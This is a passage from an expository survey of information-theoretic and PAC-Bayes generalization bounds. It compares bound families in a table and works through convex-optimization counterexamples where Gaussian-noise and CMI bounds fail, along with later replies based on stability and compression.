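The bound is tight here because Donsker–Varadhan holds with equality when the function is a multiple of the log density ratio plus a constant. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the log ratio is linear in W, as is the function in step 1. Adding noise to W changes only v, which cancels.

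If we use the average output distribution as the reference, the KL divergence becomes I(W;Z_i), and the bound is larger than the true gap by a factor of √(n log(n/(n − 1))), or 1.0003. (The paper has n − 1 in place of the first n. This must be a slip, because it would put the bound slightly below the true gap.) So mutual information did not make the earlier bounds loose here.

However, the match can fail when the coordinates have different variances. If one coordinate has variance 9.1 and the other nine have variance 0.1, the true gap is still 0.02, but the four steps give 0.058 because the log ratio and the loss weight the coordinates differently. Treating each coordinate separately restores the exact value, which works only if the loss is a sum over coordinates. Zhou and colleagues expect that choosing a better function will help in other problems too, but say that this is hard to verify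 where the true gap is unknown.

### The main families side by side

The exact bounds use μ and s, which the user does not know. Of the quantities above, only the KL divergences from the priors centered at the origin and at the average of the first 500 examples can be computed from the sample alone.

Bu and colleagues suggest estimating I(W;Z_i) by training the algorithm N times, each time on an independent sample, and applying a nearest-neighbour estimator. The bound on the estimator's mean squared error shrinks like N^(−2/(d_W + d_Z)), where d_W and d_Z are the dimensions of W and of an example. If both are 10, this is N^(−1/10), so halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many training runs.

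Estimates based on predictions or losses are more practical, as in the last section. *Exactly Tight Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via Binary Jensen-Shannon Divergence* reduces the number of examples the bound conditions on from two to one. Momeni Hamaneh and colleagues estimated several loss-based bounds for a small network on handwritten digits and for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Under the 0-1 loss, most of the estimates were close to the measured gap, and the one based on loss differences was about twice as large. On the digits with a clipped cross-entropy loss, the loss-difference estimate was 7 to 28 times the gap. They present these comparisons as descriptive, not as guarantees.

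In the table below, the rates assume that the dependence term stays fixed as n grows, unless the entry gives another condition.

| Family | What it bounds | Dependence term | Where Gaussian noise enters | Rate in n | Computable from data? | Section with the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss stability, average | Expected gap | γ | Nowhere | That of γ, often 1/n | Needs a proven γ, but no data | Training and test error |
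| Loss stability, high probability | Gap on the observed sample | γ log(1/δ) | Nowhere | 1/√n if γ shrinks at least that fast | Yes, with a proven γ | Stable algorithms |
| PAC-Bayes | Gap on the observed sample, averaged over Q | KL(Q‖P) | In Q and P, if the user chooses Gaussians | 1/√n, or 1/n with zero training loss | Yes | The common inequality |
| PAC-Bayes, prior at the expected output | Gap of the noisy predictor on the observed sample | nβ²/(2σ²) | In the predictor itself | 1/√n if β shrinks at least that fast | Yes, with a proven β | Stable algorithms |
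| Mutual information | Expected gap | I(W;S) | On the output, to keep the term finite | 1/√n | No, only through upper bounds | The common inequality |
| Gaussian surrogate of a stable algorithm | Expected gap | nβ²/(4σ²) | Only in the proof, with residual terms | 1/√n if β is of order 1/n | Needs proven constants, but no data | Gaussian noise |
| Single-example information | Expected gap | I(W;Z_i) | Optional | For the sample mean, 1/√n with the loss and 1/n with the excess loss | By repeated training, in low dimension | Distributional stability |
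| SGLD | Expected gap | Gradient lengths or differences, relative to the noise | In every training step | 1/n in the best bounds, for a fixed number of steps | Partly, from gradients during training | Gradient training |
| CMI | Expected gap | Information about n coins | On the weights, if they reveal the coins | 1/√n, or 1/n with zero training loss | Rarely | Conditional mutual information |
| Prediction- and loss-based CMI | Expected gap | Information in predictions or losses | On the predictions, if they reveal the coins | 1/√n, or exact for some loss-based versions | By repeated training, with extra labelled data | Conditional mutual information |

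## Where Gaussian noise fails, and the replies

The rates in the last table assume that the dependence term stays fixed as n grows. In some convex problems, mutual information and CMI grow at least in proportion to n, so the bounds never shrink. Adding Gaussian noise does not fix this, even though stability gives the best possible rate for the same algorithm.

### Convex problems that stability solves

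*Stochastic convex optimization* means minimizing the population loss F(w) when ℓ(w, z) is convex in w for every example z. We also assume that the loss is L-Lipschitz and that the hypotheses lie in a ball of radius r. The *excess loss* of an algorithm is its population loss minus the smallest population loss in the ball. On average, it is at most the generalization gap plus the *optimization error*, which is the training loss minus the smallest training loss in the ball.

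Gradient descent takes T steps of size η against the gradient of the training loss and projects the weights back onto the ball after each step. Bassily, Feldman, Guzmán and Talwar (2020) used uniform stability to bound its expected gap by

4L²η(√T + T/n).

The optimization error is at most r²/(2ηT) plus a much smaller term. With L = r = 1, T = n² and η = n^(−3/2), the gap is at most 8/√n and the optimization error is about 1/(2√n). For n = 10,000 the excess loss is therefore at most 0.085, whatever the dimension d. No algorithm can beat the rate 1/√n on all problems of this kind.

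Haghifam and colleagues asked whether information bounds can reach the same rate. They first adapted the bounds to this setting:

E[gap] ≤ Lr√(2 I(W;S)/n) and E[gap] ≤ Lr√(8 CMI/n).

A rate of 1/√n therefore requires I(W;S) or CMI to stay bounded as n grows.

### Gradient descent with Gaussian noise

Their counterexample draws each example as a vector of d fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and uses the loss

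ℓ(w, z) = Σ_i z(i)w(i)² + λ⟨w, z⟩ + max{0, w(1), ..., w(d)}

on the unit ball, with a tiny λ > 0. This loss is convex and 4-Lipschitz. The number of steps is T = 2n², the step size is η = 1/(n√(5n)), and the dimension is d = (3/4)T·2^n.

The dimension is so large because the argument needs coordinates that are 0 in every training example, which Haghifam and colleagues call bad coordinates, and each coordinate has only a 2^(−n) chance of being bad. For n = 20, about 600 of the roughly 629 million coordinates are bad. Gradient descent starts at zero and treats bad coordinates differently from the rest.

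1. On the other coordinates, the term with λ pushes the weights slightly below zero, and the quadratic term keeps them close to it.
2. The bad coordinates do not appear in the first two terms of the training loss. They stay at 0 and tie for the largest weight.
3. The max term then pushes the bad coordinates down one at a time, by η = 0.005 each. There are 800 steps, enough to reach all of them.

The true gap is tiny, about 0.15/n in general and about 0.0075 for n = 20. A fresh example has a 1 on about half of the bad coordinates, so each bad coordinate adds η²/2 to the population loss and nothing to the training loss.

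But the weights reveal which coordinates are bad. Every training example is 0 on all 600 of them, while an unused example matches with probability only about 2^(−600). An observer who knows the pairs can therefore recover every coin flip, and CMI takes its maximum value, n log 2. The CMI bound is then 4√(8 log 2) ≈ 9.4 for every n, although the losses of two hypotheses on the same example can differ by at most 8. The mutual information is even larger, because the list of 600 positions among 629 million carries about 8,900 nats. In general, the mutual information is of order n³.

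To hide the list, the noise must hide the effect of replacing one example. A replacement changes about half of the list and moves the weights by about 0.12, so σ would have to be about that large. But the population loss is about half the squared length of the weights, so noise of that size in 629 million dimensions would make the loss very large. The table shows the result for n = 20.

| σ | Length of the noise | Residual terms, absolute | Movement of 0.12, in multiples of σ |
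|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.025 | 0.0006 | 122,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 12,000 |
| 0.00004 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3,100 |
| 0.001 | 25, cut to 1 by the projection | 1.0 | 122 |
| 0.1 | 2,500, cut to 1 by the projection | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The residual terms add up to about σ²d until the noisy weights reach the edge of the ball. They vanish only if σ² shrinks faster than 1/d, which is exponentially small in n, whereas the movement shrinks only like 1/√n. Haghifam and colleagues prove that below some threshold for σ², I(W;S) is at least of order n³ and CMI at least of order n, while above it the residual terms stay above a constant. So no σ gives a bound that tends to zero, even if chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution. The same holds for every setting with n² or more steps at which gradient descent is known to reach the best rate.

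The earlier conversion from argument stability to information lost a factor of d^(1/4). This example shows that some dependence on the dimension is unavoidable if the noise has equal size in every direction and the residual terms enter with absolute values.

Keeping the signs would avoid the failure only through the circular argument described earlier. In the example, very large noise raises the training loss by 0.5 and the population loss by 0.4925. The difference, 0.0075, is the gap we wanted to bound.

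PAC-Bayes bounds fail on the same construction. Haghifam and colleagues show this for the classical bound, with the average output distribution as its prior, and for the bound of Grünwald and colleagues, whose prior may depend on the n pairs. With constant probability over the sample, either the complexity term or the residual terms stay above a constant for every σ. The average output distribution minimizes the KL divergence only in expectation, so another prior might give a better bound at high confidence.

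### Finer measures of information

The single-example, prediction-based and loss-based bounds also fail on a simpler problem, at least without added noise. Each example is a unit vector along one of d = 2n² axes, chosen uniformly, and the loss is −⟨w, z⟩. After n² steps of size n^(−3/2), gradient descent puts a weight of about 1/√n on each axis that occurs in the sample and zero on the others.

For n = 1,000, the loss is about −0.032 on a training example and usually 0 on an unused one. The gap is only about 0.032, but a single loss value is enough to tell a training example from an unused one. Few of the 2,000 vectors in the pairs share an axis, so nearly every coin can be inferred from the losses. The problem needs only two million dimensions, and its loss is smooth. This example shows that bounds of this type measure how recognizable the training examples are, and a difference of 0.032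 can be as easy to recognize as a difference of 1.

### Livni's bound for every accurate learner

Haghifam and colleagues study gradient descent, so another algorithm might learn equally well while revealing less. Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, rules this out for mutual information. Take any algorithm that reaches an expected excess loss of ε < 1/54 from n examples, whatever the distribution. Then there is a distribution for which, up to logarithmic factors,

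I(W;S) ≥ Σ_i I(W;Z_i) ≥ c·d/(ε⁵n⁶).

An algorithm with the best rate has ε of order 1/√n, so its mutual information must be of order d/n^(7/2). The mutual information bound on the gap is then at least of order √d/n^(9/4), which does not shrink if d grows like n^(9/2). The constant c in the proof is about 3 × 10^(−29), so the theorem describes growth rates but gives no useful numbers for problems of practical size.

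The hard loss is ℓ(w, z) = ‖w − z‖², where each coordinate of z is 1/√d or −1/√d. The proof has four steps.

1. The excess loss is the expected squared distance from W to the mean of the data, so an accurate learner must estimate most coordinates of the mean well.
2. Consider one coordinate, scaled to ±1, whose mean p is itself random and uniform between −1/3 and 1/3. Always guessing zero gives a mean squared error of 1/27. A lemma from research on privacy attacks, known as a *fingerprinting lemma*, implies that if an estimate has at most half that error, its error must correlate with the sum of the observed values minus p.
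3. Correlation requires information. If X has mean zero and lies in [−1, 1], E Y² ≤ 1 and E[XY] = b, then I(X;Y) ≥ b⁴/8.
4. Each coordinate may reveal very little, but the contributions of d coordinates add up.

The theorem still applies when noise is added to the learner, unless the noise makes the learner too inaccurate to solve the problem. Livni also explains why this doesn't contradict the bounds for SGLD and the Gibbs posterior, which do not depend explicitly on the dimension. Those bounds depend on a noise level or temperature, and keeping them small on the hard distributions requires so much randomness that the training loss is large.

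Livni's theorem does not cover CMI, which never exceeds n log 2. A learner can always lower its CMI by ignoring most of its data. If it uses only √n examples, its CMI is at most √n log 2, but its excess loss is of order n^(−1/4). Livni asked whether any algorithm with the best excess-loss rate has a CMI well below √n.

Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) proved in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* that, for the loss −⟨w, z⟩ in sufficiently high dimension, every algorithm that reaches excess loss ε on all distributions has conditional mutual information (CMI) of at least order 1/ε² on some distribution. At the best rate, ε is of order 1/√n, so CMI is of order n and the bound does not shrink as n grows. The dimension needs to grow only polynomially in n. For strongly convex losses, the minimum CMI is of order 1/ε, which is again proportional to the number of examples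 that the best learners need. Both results are tight, and both also hold for the version of CMI that takes one pair of examples at a time.

The large CMI also means that an attacker can identify many of the training examples. Attias and colleagues construct an attack that receives the learned hypothesis W, the data distribution and one example, and decides whether the example was in the training sample. For any learner with the best rate, the attack identifies a constant fraction of the training examples and almost never mistakes a fresh example for one. Such an attack is possible because of how the score ⟨W, Z_i − μ⟩ behaves, where μ is the mean of the data. If the learner is accurate, W must point towards μ, which the learner can estimate only from its sample, so the average score on training examples has to be of order 1/√n. The score of a fresh example is typically only 1/√d, so the two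 are easy to tell apart when d is much larger than n.

This average score is also the generalization gap for the loss −⟨w, z⟩. If examples have length at most 1 and the loss is −L⟨w, z⟩, the gap is L E⟨W, μ̂ − μ⟩ ≤ Lr E‖μ̂ − μ‖ ≤ Lr/√n, where μ̂ is the sample mean and μ is the true mean. This bound holds for every algorithm whose output stays in the ball of radius r. Livni makes a similar point about the squared distance, so older methods that don't use information easily bound the gap for these losses.

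A *sample compression scheme* is an algorithm that can rebuild its output from k of the training examples, as a support vector machine can from its support vectors. Its CMI is at most k log(2n), so Attias and colleagues also conclude that a learner with the best rate on these problems cannot be a compression scheme with a fixed k.

### Multiplying information by stability

The information bounds for convex problems contain the factor Lr, which bounds the loss and does not shrink with n. *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Wang and Mao, 2023) replaces this factor with a measure of stability.

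They start from the replace-one identity. Let W and W^i be the hypotheses learned from two neighbouring samples, and show an observer both of them together with one of the two examples in which the samples differ, chosen by a fair coin. Let J_i be the information that this gives about which hypothesis came from a sample containing the example. Let Δ_i be the largest difference between the losses of W and W^i at any example that could have been in this position. Their bound is

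|E gap| ≤ (1/n) Σ_i E[Δ_i √(2J_i)],

with J_i computed for the given pair of hypotheses. The proof applies the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to the loss difference with a random sign, which lies between −Δ_i and Δ_i and averages to zero if the coin is independent of the example.

*Sample-conditioned hypothesis stability* is their name for four constants that limit loss differences such as Δ_i. Three are averages over samples, and the fourth is the worst case over only the hypotheses the algorithm can return. Because J_i is at most log 2, the bound never exceeds 1.18 times the average of Δ_i.

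This bound recovers the rate 1/√n on both counterexamples of Haghifam and colleagues. In the problem with the axes, replacing one example changes two weights of size 1/√n, so Δ_i is about 1/√n. For n = 1,000 the bound is 0.037, close to the true gap of 0.032. But J_i is at its maximum here because the example shown to the observer identifies the hypothesis, so the whole improvement comes from the stability factor. The replace-one identity alone gives 0.032.

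Averaging helps more when the worst case is rare. Suppose each example is u or −u with equal chance, for a unit vector u, the loss is −L⟨w, z⟩, and the learner minimizes the training loss. For odd n it returns ru or −ru, whichever agrees with the majority. One example can flip the majority, so the loss stability constant is 2Lr, the largest possible value, but replacing an example with a fresh one flips the majority with probability only about 0.4/√n. The true gap is about 0.80Lr/√n, and Wang and Mao's bound is about 0.94Lr/√n. The output is a single bit, so the ordinary mutual information bound also works and gives 1.18Lr/√n. Haghifam and colleagues use this example to show that their adapted bounds are tight up to a constant.

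Wang and Mao also state a bound of √2 γ times the average of √I(W;Z_i), where γ is the loss stability constant. It cannot be correct as stated. Let the examples be fair coin flips, let the output W be the number of heads, and let the loss at z be the number of training flips that differ from z. Replacing one flip changes the loss by at most 1, so γ = 1. The generalization gap is 1/2, because a training flip never differs from itself. For n = 100, I(W;Z_i) is about 0.005 nats, so the formula gives only 0.1. Their version that conditions the information between W and Z_i on W^i gives about 0.83 here, which is a valid bound.

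### Compressing the hypothesis first

The lower bounds of Livni and of Attias and colleagues apply to accurate learners. The later replies avoid them by using a surrogate that exists only in the proof, which can be inaccurate as long as its generalization gap is close to that of the original algorithm.

In the example with the bad coordinates, the learned weights have length only about 0.12, so we can replace them with the zero vector, which carries no information about the training data. The absolute residual terms of this surrogate add up to about 0.0075, which equals the true gap and shrinks like 1/n. The failure is therefore specific to Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction.

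Sefidgaran and Zaidi (2023), in *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds via Variable-Size Compressibility*, prove a PAC-Bayes bound that allows any compressed version of the hypothesis in place of the original, with a penalty for the difference. Adding independent noise is only one way to compress. Sefidgaran and Zaidi show that their bound resolves published limitations of classical PAC-Bayes bounds. In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) note that the corresponding mutual information bound gives a rate of 1/n on the example of Haghifam and colleagues.

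The 2025 paper extends the approach to CMI. It projects the weights into a few dimensions with a random matrix that does not depend on the data, adds noise there, and maps the result back to the original space. It then bounds the gap by the CMI of the low-dimensional noisy vector plus the change in the gap that these steps cause.

For the loss −L⟨w, z⟩, one dimension is enough. Let θ be a vector of independent standard Gaussians, and keep only the number ⟨θ, W⟩ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation r. This number carries at most (1/2) log 2 ≈ 0.35 nats about the sample, so it cannot identify n coins. Multiplying it by θ gives a vector whose average over θ and the noise is W. Because the loss is linear, replacing W with this vector does not change the expected gap. Sefidgaran and colleagues obtain a bound of 8Lr/√n for every algorithm and every distribution. This bound covers the hard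 problem of Attias and colleagues and, with a different constant, the squared-distance problem of Livni.

The projection is not essential for a linear loss. Ordinary Gaussian noise with σ = r also leaves the expected gap unchanged if we do not project the noisy hypothesis back onto the ball. The noisy hypothesis has at most half a nat of mutual information with the sample, which again gives a bound of order Lr/√n. The direct argument above gives Lr/√n without any information measure, so 8Lr/√n is not a better guarantee for these problems, but it shows that CMI bounds can reach the right rate with a suitable surrogate. For a wider family of losses that depend on w through an inner product and need not be convex, Sefidgaran and colleagues project to about √n dimensions and get a rate of n^(−1/4).

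Sefidgaran and colleagues also conclude that memorization is not necessary for good generalization. For the loss −⟨w, z⟩, they turn any learner into one with nearly the same expected gap whose output does not allow an attack like the one above. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because an algorithm that always returns the same hypothesis also has no gap and memorizes nothing, whereas Attias and colleagues showed that memorization is necessary for accuracy. The constructed hypotheses also lie far outside the ball. In the dimensions that the attack requires, their expected squared length grows at least like n³, so the theorem of Attias and colleagues does not apply to them. Sefidgaran and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the two results do not contradict each other. They also give a version that keeps the population loss close to that of the original learner.

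Another reply lets the perturbation depend on the sample. Peng and colleagues, whose omniscient trajectory appeared in the section on gradient training, report a rate of 1/√n for gradient descent on all convex Lipschitz problems over a bounded set. In their interpretation, accurate learners memorize a lot but are close to other learners that memorize little. The earlier warning about circular arguments applies here too, because the rate can come entirely from a separate bound on the residual term.

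### Worst cases and particular distributions

All these counterexamples are worst cases. The theorems of Livni and of Attias and colleagues allow the distribution to depend on the learner and on n, so neither implies that the learner carries much information under the distribution someone actually has. Haghifam and colleagues choose the loss and the distribution to defeat gradient descent, in a dimension that roughly doubles with each additional example. They say their results cast doubt on Gaussian noise as a tool for studying deep learning, but their theorem does not establish that much. Its loss has a corner, and they leave open whether Gaussian noise also fails for smooth or strongly convex losses.

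The earlier results for estimating a mean and for trained neural networks still stand. Information bounds can also work on convex problems if the data are simple enough. Suppose that, under the actual distribution, the loss depends on only 10 directions of w, however many weights there are. The surrogate exists only in the proof, so it can add noise just in those 10 directions. If gradient descent starts at zero, its weights stay in the space those directions span. Let L = r = 1, n = 10,000 and σ = 0.001. The mutual information is then at most 5 log(1 + 1/(10σ²)) ≈ 58 nats, which bounds the noisy gap by 0.107, and the residual terms add at most 0.006. The total bound is 0.113, compared with 0.080 from uniform stability.
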